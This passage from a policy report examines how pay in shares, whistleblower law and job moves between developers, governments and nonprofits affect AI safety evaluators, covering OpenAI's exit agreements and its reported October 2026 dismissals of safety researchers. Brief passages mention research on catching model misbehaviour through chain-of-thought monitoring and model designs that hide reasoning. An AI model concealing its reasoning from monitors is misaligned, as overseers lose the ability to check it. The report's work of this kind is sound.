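Another objection to cash pay is that colleagues may trust evaluators less. They may accept a costly decision from someone who also stands to lose money, but resent it from someone who seems to belong to a separate group. Supporters of cash pay reply that a risk estimate should carry the same weight however loyal the evaluator seems, and that a company where it doesn't has a broken process. They are right about how a company should work, but much of the evidence is subjective, and a developer's leaders can overrule an evaluator they don't trust. Evaluators also rely on colleagues to tell them about problems.

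The argument about credibility is weak. The trust objection holds, but it is mainly a reason to keep evaluators close to the teams they examine, and a developer could do that while paying them in cash rather than shares.

An employee can also turn down shares without waiting for a change in policy, but she would give up a large part of her pay, which she may need for her family or intend to donate. If only safety staff did this, strong researchers who care about money would have another reason to choose different work. No study appears to have compared the judgements of AI evaluators who receive shares with those of evaluators paid only in cash, so the case for cash is still based on reasoning about incentives.

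### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise itself secret. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, which is supposed to be safe from the employer. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers, which would have left them with equity they could not sell.

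Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He had reason to think he would lose all of it by refusing, whereas the invented evaluator, whose award was about the same size, faced a rise of 5 percentage points in her chance of losing it.

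After the press coverage, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. The following month, it gave former staff the same limits as current staff for selling shares in tender offers.

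The changes removed a direct penalty for speaking after leaving, but employees still lose their unvested shares when they leave. Public embarrassment prompted the changes, since the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about this gap. Sayidali and colleagues summarise the signatories' complaint that confidentiality agreements kept staff quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

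### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees, whom the press identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni studied how to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering or acting. Balesni also ran evaluations, and Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

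Korbak's job also involved helping outsiders examine his employer. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, when METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI gave researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, six days of access to its offices, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, staff at several AI companies had discussed new model designs that would do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni helped write a similar one at OpenAI and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.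 He says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it and removed company secrets before sharing it with him.

OpenAI and Korbak disagreed about METR's access. OpenAI says Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, a private messaging app.

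On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

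OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Its 9 October statement, reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), refers to clear policies and to a "significant breach of trust" that goes beyond anything in the researchers' own account. OpenAI denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and that the company did not link the dismissals to METR.

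Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to outside evaluators. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He believes the company dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

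Wang says OpenAI gave her a different explanation, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her the access for recruiting and, in her account, failed to remove it when she asked. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said that the access itself was not a problem, which makes the reason Wang reports harder to understand.

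All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. These denials do not directly contradict OpenAI, because an employee could break a rule about approved apps without revealing any secrets. OpenAI says that Signal was not an approved app but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are a normal security precaution in Silicon Valley. The two sides may disagree more about whether the conduct deserved dismissal than about what happened.

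Some evidence suggests that OpenAI did not dismiss people for criticism alone. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition calling for slower AI development. Three weeks before OpenAI announced the dismissals, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. But unlike most other critics, Korbak and Balesni worked closely with outsiders, which fits both OpenAI's account and theirs.

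OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which policies they broke. It is also unclear whether the company found the source of the leak or how much unvested equity each researcher lost. The most useful evidence might come from the other employees OpenAI questioned. If some of them had also used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, the company would need to explain why it treated the researchers differently.

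On 29 October, 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They asked for answers by 13 November and a promise that OpenAI would not dismiss staff for sharing safety information. Their letter also cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

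OpenAI has dismissed safety staff in disputed circumstances before. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the allegation was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for taking security concerns to the board. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Because the facts of each case are disputed, the cases together don't prove that OpenAI retaliates.

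Colleagues still have to decide how safe it is to talk to an evaluator. In the invented example, the evaluator's loss depends on her estimate of the chance of dismissal, and an unexplained dismissal can raise that estimate even if the company acted properly. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. OpenAI says it agrees with the researchers' request for open discussion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that the company would say this whether or not it meant it. He suggests watching whether it writes clear rules for working with outside safety organisations, which the three researchers also requested.

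The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI had not done so by late October, when it announced that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

### Boeing's authorised representatives

Aircraft makers have faced a similar problem for much longer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. These engineers, called authorised representatives, act for the FAA when they check designs against its rules. But Boeing selects and pays them, and decides whether to promote them.

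The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined this arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Its final report, published by the Democratic majority's staff in September 2020, includes results from a survey Boeing ran among its authorised representatives in November 2016. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it.

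Boeing ran the survey itself before either crash, so the crashes could not have influenced the answers. But the survey recorded perceptions, and "potential" pressure could cover anything from a tactless question to a threat. It did not measure how often anyone changed a technical finding. The 29% who feared the consequences matter as much as the 39%, because their answers suggest that a company could receive few complaints while many of its engineers felt under pressure.

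The committee also described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a malfunction of the flight-control software later involved in both crashes. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Several authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. They may have stayed silent for other reasons, such as assuming that trained pilots would respond faster.

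Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that made it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with these engineers' certification work. The law also gave the FAA a say in who could do the job. Boeing later reorganised the engineers' management. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

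Like Boeing's representatives, evaluators at an AI developer depend on their employer for pay and promotion. Shares usually make up a much smaller part of an aerospace engineer's pay than of an AI researcher's, so the survey is a reason to doubt that paying evaluators only in cash would free them from pressure. But its percentages can't be applied to AI. Boeing's representatives have detailed technical standards and a formal duty to a public regulator, which they can cite when a manager objects. Most evaluators inside AI developers have neither, so they may be easier to pressure, though nobody has published a comparable survey of them.

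### Whistleblower protection

A law that forbids retaliation could make an evaluator less afraid of reporting a problem. If it cut the added chance of dismissal from 5 percentage points to 2, the expected loss in the invented example would fall from $100,000 to $40,000. Her actual protection would depend on where she works, what she reports and whom she tells.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU Whistleblower Directive |
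|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Bill, still pending in early November 2026 | Has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Who it protects | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others |
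| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a failure to deal with a specific danger | Breaches of EU law |
| Main gaps | Contractors, and employees whose work does not involve these risks | Everyone, until Congress passes it | Dangers that break no EU rule, and probably most staff employed outside the EU |

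SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues consider this threshold too high. An evaluator who reports a serious but smaller danger would have to show that the developer had broken SB 53, or rely on other laws for protection. If an evaluator protected by the act shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the employer must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The act also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report problems internally.

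The federal bill sets a lower bar. It would protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal whistleblower law has used this standard for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. They want Congress to strengthen the bill but call it the strongest proposal so far. The bill would also stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration.

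EU law covers some dangers that SB 53 does not. The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who has good reason to think her company failed to do this can report a breach without estimating how many people could die. If the company later dismisses her, it has to prove that it did so for another reason. But the EU whistleblower directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so a researcher employed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it.

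None of the three is designed for the kind of contact that Korbak says he lost his job over. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to a private evaluator such as METR. The federal bill also directs outside reports to public authorities. Korbak could argue that OpenAI punished him for raising concerns with his managers, but he would have to show that those concerns met the law's standard. OpenAI's own rules would still govern his ordinary conversations with METR.

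Outside evaluators have even less protection. SB 53 covers only a developer's employees. The federal bill might cover an evaluator who works for the developer under contract, but an evaluator whose nonprofit receives only access to the model may not count as a contractor. Employment law can do little for someone whom the developer never employed and can decline to invite back.

The federal bill's prospects are uncertain. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Negotiators were still working on the final version of that bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers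 Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. If the protections don't pass in either bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

A different bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the protection Californians already have. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would replace state safety laws for the most advanced models with federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, has since been reworking it to override only state laws that are less strict. Whether SB 53's whistleblower rules would stay in force depends on the final wording.

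## Moves between evaluators, government and developers

An evaluator who works for a government or a nonprofit can still hope to work for one of the developers she examines, even if she owns no shares in them. Developers usually pay much more than governments, and they need people who know how to test models. Researchers use the term "revolving door" for the movement of staff between an overseer and the organisations it oversees. Critics tend to assume it makes overseers lenient, while some economists think it can also make them more accurate.

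### Two ways to win a job

Suppose an evaluator at a government institute tests models from three developers and would like to join one of them. She could go easy on that company's models to win its favor, or she could test them harder than anyone else does, because a company that needs good testers will notice who finds the faults that others miss.

| What researchers can look at | If leniency wins jobs | If skill wins jobs |
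|---|---|---|
| Whom companies hire | Overseers who treated them generously | Overseers whose judgements proved accurate |
| Which decisions change | Decisions about likely employers | All decisions |
| What happens when companies hire more people | Overseers become more generous to likely employers | Overseers become more accurate |
| How good the future employer's approved work is | Worse than other approved work | About as good as other approved work |

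Both theories can be right, since an overseer might work harder on most cases and still favour one company. Simple comparisons can also make deserved approvals look like favouritism. If a company employs excellent engineers, an honest overseer will approve more of its work and may also want to work there.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, write this problem as an equation:

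*y* = *θx* + *η* + *ε*

Here *y* is how generously an overseer treats a company and *x* is how much she wants to work there. The other two terms add up to the treatment she honestly thinks the company deserves. Of these, only *η* can be correlated with *x*, as in the example of the excellent engineers. If *θ* is above zero, wanting the job has made her treat the company more generously. Researchers can't observe *x* or *η* directly, so they need data that can separate the two.

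### Patent examiners

The US patent office provides unusually good data for this purpose. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors. The office assigns applications roughly at random within small specialist groups, so an examiner can't choose easy ones from a firm she likes. The examiner and the firm know each other's identity. Supervisors approve most junior examiners' decisions with little checking. After two years, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 including bonuses, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000.

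Tabakovic and Wollmann matched just over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 with public registers that show where former examiners went to work. The patent office granted 63% of the applications. Examiners granted patents more often to the firms that later hired them, by 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points, a relative increase of 12.6% to 17.6%. The lowest estimate compares each examiner's decisions about her future employer with her decisions about other firms, and adjusts for how often each firm usually succeeds, so it can't be explained by some firms filing better applications or some examiners being more lenient in general.

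The examiners also favour firms that might have hired them but didn't. An examiner who took a job in Chicago was probably interested in other Chicago firms too. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that the grant rate of examiners who left was about 5 percentage points higher for other firms in the same postal area as their future employer, and about 2 points higher for firms elsewhere in the same city.

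Two further checks make it less likely that examiners favoured firms simply because they honestly thought well of them. First, private firms hired three times as many examiners in strong years such as 2005 as in weak years such as 2009, and the favouritism was greater when firms were hiring. An examiner's honest opinion of a firm shouldn't depend on the economy. Second, examiners who left tended to take jobs near their old universities, and they had granted more patents to firms in those areas, while examiners who stayed at the patent office had not. They had all chosen their universities before they became examiners, so a good experience with a firm's applications can't have caused the pattern.

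Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a rough but common measure of an invention's importance. If the favoured firms had simply filed better applications, their patents should have received at least as many citations as others.

An unspoken understanding between examiners and law firms, or a habit of courtesy towards the profession, would produce the same results as deals between them, and Tabakovic and Wollmann do not claim that deals were made. They also found that examiners who later left approved patents at a rate about 4.5 percentage points higher across all applicants, but they are reluctant to treat this as evidence of capture. They cannot tell from their data whether the hope of a law firm job made examiners work harder overall.

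AI evaluators resemble patent examiners in that outsiders rarely check their work before a release, and the developer usually knows who is testing its model. But examiners grant patents themselves, while most evaluators only report their findings. An evaluator who wanted to help a developer would have to run a weaker test or soften the wording of a report, which researchers would find much harder to count than patent grants.

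### Credit analysts

Analysts at credit rating agencies are more like evaluators in this respect, because they publish an opinion about a borrower and leave investors to decide what to do. They also often take jobs at companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark, because those agencies should also have raised their ratings if a company had really become a safer borrower.

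Cornaggia and her co-authors found that analysts inflated their ratings of future employers before changing jobs, but found no evidence that they did so for other companies. Investors also learned less about the companies' condition from the inflated ratings. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary).

*The Revolving-Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (2014), a study from the University of California, Los Angeles, looked at analysts who advised investors on shares and later joined a company they covered. In their last year before the move, they changed their forecasts, price targets and recommendations in ways that suggest they were trying to please that company.

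Good evidence also supports the skill theory. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) linked the careers of 245 analysts at Moody's, a large rating agency, to 24,406 ratings of securities issued between 2000 and 2009. Investment banks arranged and sold these securities. Later, 27% of the analysts joined a prestigious bank that sold securities rated by Moody's, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated personally.

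Kempf judged each analyst's accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected her ratings. A separate team made the corrections, so the analyst couldn't hide her mistakes. An analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average was 5.5 percentage points, or 78%, more likely to get a job at one of these banks. Kempf found the same relationship when she measured accuracy by investors' losses.

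Banks may simply have picked the most talented analysts, in which case the hope of a job need not have changed anyone's work. Kempf therefore tested whether the same analyst became more accurate when the chance of a bank job rose. One test used sudden changes in how many people investment banks wanted to hire. Another used the departures of analysts who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated other kinds of securities. Both suggest that a rise of one standard deviation in the chance of a bank job improved an analyst's accuracy by about 40%.

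But Kempf also found signs of favouritism. Optimism about a particular bank's deals raised an analyst's chance of getting a job at that bank, although general optimism did not help an analyst's prospects. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school, reports that departing analysts rated their future employers' securities less accurately in their last year at Moody's. In an early draft, Kempf notes that these securities made up only a small fraction of the departing analysts' work.

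### Securities lawyers and bank supervisors

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, also seem to gain from a reputation for toughness. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe a 2015 study by deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, who found that law firms defending companies against the SEC hire its harsher lawyers. Clients under investigation will pay for lawyers who know how to build a strong case and where such cases are weak. But the finding isn't about particular defendants, so a lawyer could still have been harsh in general and gentle towards a future employer's clients.

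The evidence on bank supervisors has a similar gap. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) is one of a group of studies that compared states or periods and, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann's summary, tended not to find capture. Such comparisons could detect general leniency among supervisors, but they might easily miss a favour to one bank. If a supervisor oversees 20 banks and is 10 percentage points less likely to penalise the one she hopes to join, her average penalty rate falls by only half a percentage point.

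### Why the studies disagree

The studies of individual employers found favouritism, while the evidence for skill comes mostly from overseers' work as a whole. Kempf's data contain both patterns. For example, an analyst might rate 100 securities, five of them from the bank she will join. The hope of a job makes her more careful, so she makes ten fewer mistakes on the other 95, but she makes two extra mistakes in the bank's favour. She makes eight fewer mistakes overall, even though her ratings of that bank have become biased.

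By contrast, an AI evaluator who tests models from three developers equally often would do a third of her work on each, and all of it on possible employers. The patent examiners favoured firms that never hired them, so she might go easy on all three. With so few companies in the field, the benefits of extra effort and the harm from favouritism would occur in the same evaluations.

Whether anyone catches mistakes matters too. Moody's had a second team that corrected ratings, while supervisors at the patent office mostly approved decisions with little scrutiny. Tabakovic and Wollmann also suggest that markets discipline credit analysts but not government employees. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) notes that researchers have reached different conclusions about different agencies. Other people can check some of an AI evaluator's work by testing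 the model after its release, but they can't easily repeat work that relied on special access, such as tests of a version with its safeguards switched off.

The kind of job on offer could also make a difference. A developer that wants to find faults before its customers do has a good reason to hire a harsh evaluator, but one filling a government relations post may prefer a friendly official. No published study has compared AI evaluators' results with their later jobs, so the claim that either kind of vacancy changes their judgement is inferred from other professions.

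### Why counting moves proves little

Bien and Prasad (2016) traced the later careers of the FDA staff who reviewed cancer drugs and found that many of those who left later worked for or advised drug companies. Such career histories don't show how a reviewer treated any drug, though people often cite them as evidence of bias. A reviewer may have been strict with the company that later hired her. To find favouritism, researchers would have to compare her decisions about that company with her other decisions, and with other reviewers' decisions about the same company.

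According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Wollmann works, former SEC staff filed 789 notices over five years saying they intended to represent outside companies before the agency. Some filed within days of leaving. Nobody had proved that any of them had done the companies favours in return for the work.

A low count of job moves can mislead too. If 50 reviewers hope for a job at the same company and it hires one, all 50 may have been lenient, but a study of people who changed jobs would include only one of them.

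### Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano has worked for developers, a nonprofit and a government testing body, and now helps oversee a developer. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He contributed to a training method in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem.

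The center also housed the team that became METR. TIME reports that Beth Barnes started the team alone in 2022, after three years at OpenAI, and that it became a separate organisation in December 2023. METR was one of the groups that investigated the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Christiano now sits on a committee that may therefore have to assess the findings of an organisation that began within his own.

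In 2024 Christiano joined the US government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, where he designed and ran tests of leading developers' models. According to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), he gave up his membership of the body that oversees Anthropic when he entered government. The article also reports that he once shared a home with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. His many ties make it hard to guess which company they would favour.

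On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano was joining its board and the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. According to the announcement, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported less precisely that he was joining both boards.

Christiano still has a role in government. The foundation describes him as a senior technical adviser at CAISI and says that, in that job, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from "all model evaluations". Recusal means staying out of work in which a person has a conflicting interest. His recusal covers every developer's models, so he also can't help OpenAI by judging its rivals harshly. However, CAISI can no longer use one of its most experienced people to test models.

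The recusal covers only his future government work. It can't show whether the prospect of a job at OpenAI affected his earlier tests of the company's models, though there is no public evidence that it did. To find out, someone would have to compare his assessments with those of other evaluators who tested the same models. Even then, one person's record would probably be too short to reveal a small bias.

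Christiano's public views make it seem unlikely that his OpenAI board seat was a reward for leniency. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He said his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge all developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

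A company looking for a compliant director would be unlikely to choose someone who says this in public. OpenAI may still benefit from a well-known critic's reputation, and Financial News reports suspicions that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation. His committee votes would be much better evidence of his independence than his career, but OpenAI does not routinely publish them.

### The brief appointment of Collin Burns

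In April 2026, the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, then replaced him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had properly started. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still in the process of joining. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

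Other outlets report that he was dismissed. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes a director whom the government hired "and then fired within days". The department has not publicly given his ties to Anthropic as the reason he left.

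If those ties were the reason, the government may have been worried about more than independence. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. An ordinary conflict of interest would also have applied to OpenAI, Burns's former employer, and recusal might have resolved both conflicts. Five months later, CAISI kept Christiano as an adviser even though he had joined OpenAI's board. The two jobs were very different, but his case suggests the government did not object to every tie to a developer.

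Fall had spent his career in government science and had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the administration did not disclose why. Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent institute, took over temporarily. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks, but ABC News found the post still empty in early November. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had stopped publishing its research.

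Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently begun asking the centre's staff to report to it informally. A director with no ties to any developer would still need the administration's goodwill to keep the job. Hiring only people without industry ties does little to make a testing body independent when the government can replace its head in days.

### Other moves in AI

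A former employer can influence an evaluator without offering her anything. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, where he became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that he once expected the most useful safety research to happen inside developers. He now considers that a mistake and blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He thinks groupthink and shared preferences keep developers' safety work within a fairly narrow range.

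Barnes, by contrast, told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and thought she would be more effective outside it. So while some former employees bring a company's outlook with them, others leave because they reject it. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that among lobbyists, past relationships usually influence behaviour more than future jobs do. If the same is true of AI evaluators, rules about their next job would not address the influence of their past relationships.

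Several officials with broader roles have joined developers. Dean Ball helped draft the White House's AI Action Plan in 2025 and left after its publication, according to FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*. Page (2026), in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*, reports that he took a job at OpenAI in June 2026. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee about four months after leaving the National Security Agency (Peters, *Former head of NSA joins OpenAI board*). Anthropic brought on Chris Liddell, a former White House deputy chief of staff (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*). Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, was instead taking a smaller role there alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford, the Cabinet Office announced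 in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The table lists these and other moves. Senior and well-known people are overrepresented in it because journalists rarely notice when a junior evaluator changes jobs. Nobody has published a count of the people who stayed where they were, so the table can't be used to estimate how common moves are.

| Direction | Person | Move | Date | Source |
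|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to government | Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind to the UK AI Security Institute | Started April 2024 | *Reflections on AISI* |
| Developer to government | Collin Burns | Formerly at Anthropic and OpenAI; chosen to lead CAISI, replaced within days | April 2026 | Mitchell |
| Nonprofit to government | Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center to the US AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Financial News |
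| Government to developer | Paul Nakasone | National Security Agency to OpenAI's board and safety committee | June 2024 | Peters |
| Government to developer | Chris Liddell | Former White House official to Anthropic's board | February 2026 | Washington Examiner |
| Government to developer | Dean Ball | Former White House adviser to OpenAI | June 2026 | Page |
| Government to developer | Matt Clifford | Chair of a UK research funding agency to Anthropic | September 2026 | Financial News |
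| Government to developer | Paul Christiano | CAISI, where he remains an adviser, to the OpenAI Foundation's board and safety committee | September 2026 | OpenAI Foundation |
| Government to nonprofit | Geoffrey Irving | UK AI Security Institute to a new research organisation | Announced in 2026 | *Reflections on AISI* |
| Government to university | Jade Leung | Full-time to part-time work for the UK government, with a Stanford fellowship | September 2026 | Cabinet Office |

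Christiano is the only person in the table who went from testing models for a government to overseeing a developer. The others who joined developers had worked on policy, intelligence or research funding. Their moves could affect how governments treat AI companies, but they aren't evidence of whether evaluators soften their findings in the hope of a job.

### Cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues propose several protections, including a cooling-off period that would stop evaluators, for some time, from joining a developer whose models they had tested or from testing a former employer's models. Evaluators would have less to gain from doing a developer a favour, because the developer could not hire them soon afterwards and might not need them once the period ended. Rules on an evaluation group's funding, such as METR's, can't do this because they don't restrict where its staff work next.

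But Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results alone do not justify restricting where officials may work after they leave. A ban might deter capable people from joining an agency by closing off the jobs that suit them best, and those who did join might put in less effort. Kempf's results support the worry about effort. She expects a ban covering only companies an analyst has recently rated to do less damage than one covering the whole industry.

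That compromise would work less well in AI. A credit analyst barred from one bank can apply to many others, but for an evaluator who tests all three leading developers' models, even a narrow ban would cover the companies most likely to hire her. If she earned $200,000 a year at a government institute and could earn $600,000 at a developer, a year's wait without pay would cost her $600,000. Spread over three years at the institute, that loss would equal her entire salary.

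The institute could pay her during the wait, but it may not have the money. ABC News puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If five evaluators left each year and each received $200,000 while waiting, the payments would take a tenth of the budget. The British institute could afford this more easily.

Restrictions on hiring from developers shrink the pool of candidates, because much of the relevant experience is inside those companies. Suppose 100 people could lead a testing team, and 60 of them have recently worked for one of three developers, 20 at each. If the institute bars all 60, it has 40 candidates left. If it hires from the whole group but keeps people away from their former employer's models, 80 of the 100 can work on any given developer's models. Irving used his farewell post to urge experienced researchers to apply for his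 job, which suggests that senior people are already hard to find.

Barring evaluators from testing a former employer's models therefore looks better than barring institutes from hiring former developer staff. For people leaving an institute, a sensible minimum is to report any job talks with a developer and immediately stop testing its models. The credit analysts' ratings of future employers became less accurate shortly before they left, when some of them may already have been discussing jobs. But this rule would not cover an evaluator who only hopes for an offer, and the patent study suggests that hope alone can influence decisions.

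A review after she leaves could catch some of what the rule misses. Since 2010, US law has required credit rating agencies to disclose when analysts move to companies they helped to rate, and to review the ratings. When an evaluator joins a developer, her former colleagues could repeat some of the tests she ran on its models during her last year at the institute. The review would come too late to stop a release, but she would know while testing that her work could be checked later. It would not shrink the pool of candidates, and it would cost far less than paying people to wait. The developer would have to agree to keep the tested versions available, because a company can change or withdraw a model within months.

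## Who selects and pays outside evaluators

Outside evaluators don't get their salaries from the developer whose models they test, but the groups that employ them still depend on that developer. A group may need the developer's fees. It always needs the developer's permission to access an unreleased model, and it usually hopes to be invited to test the next one.

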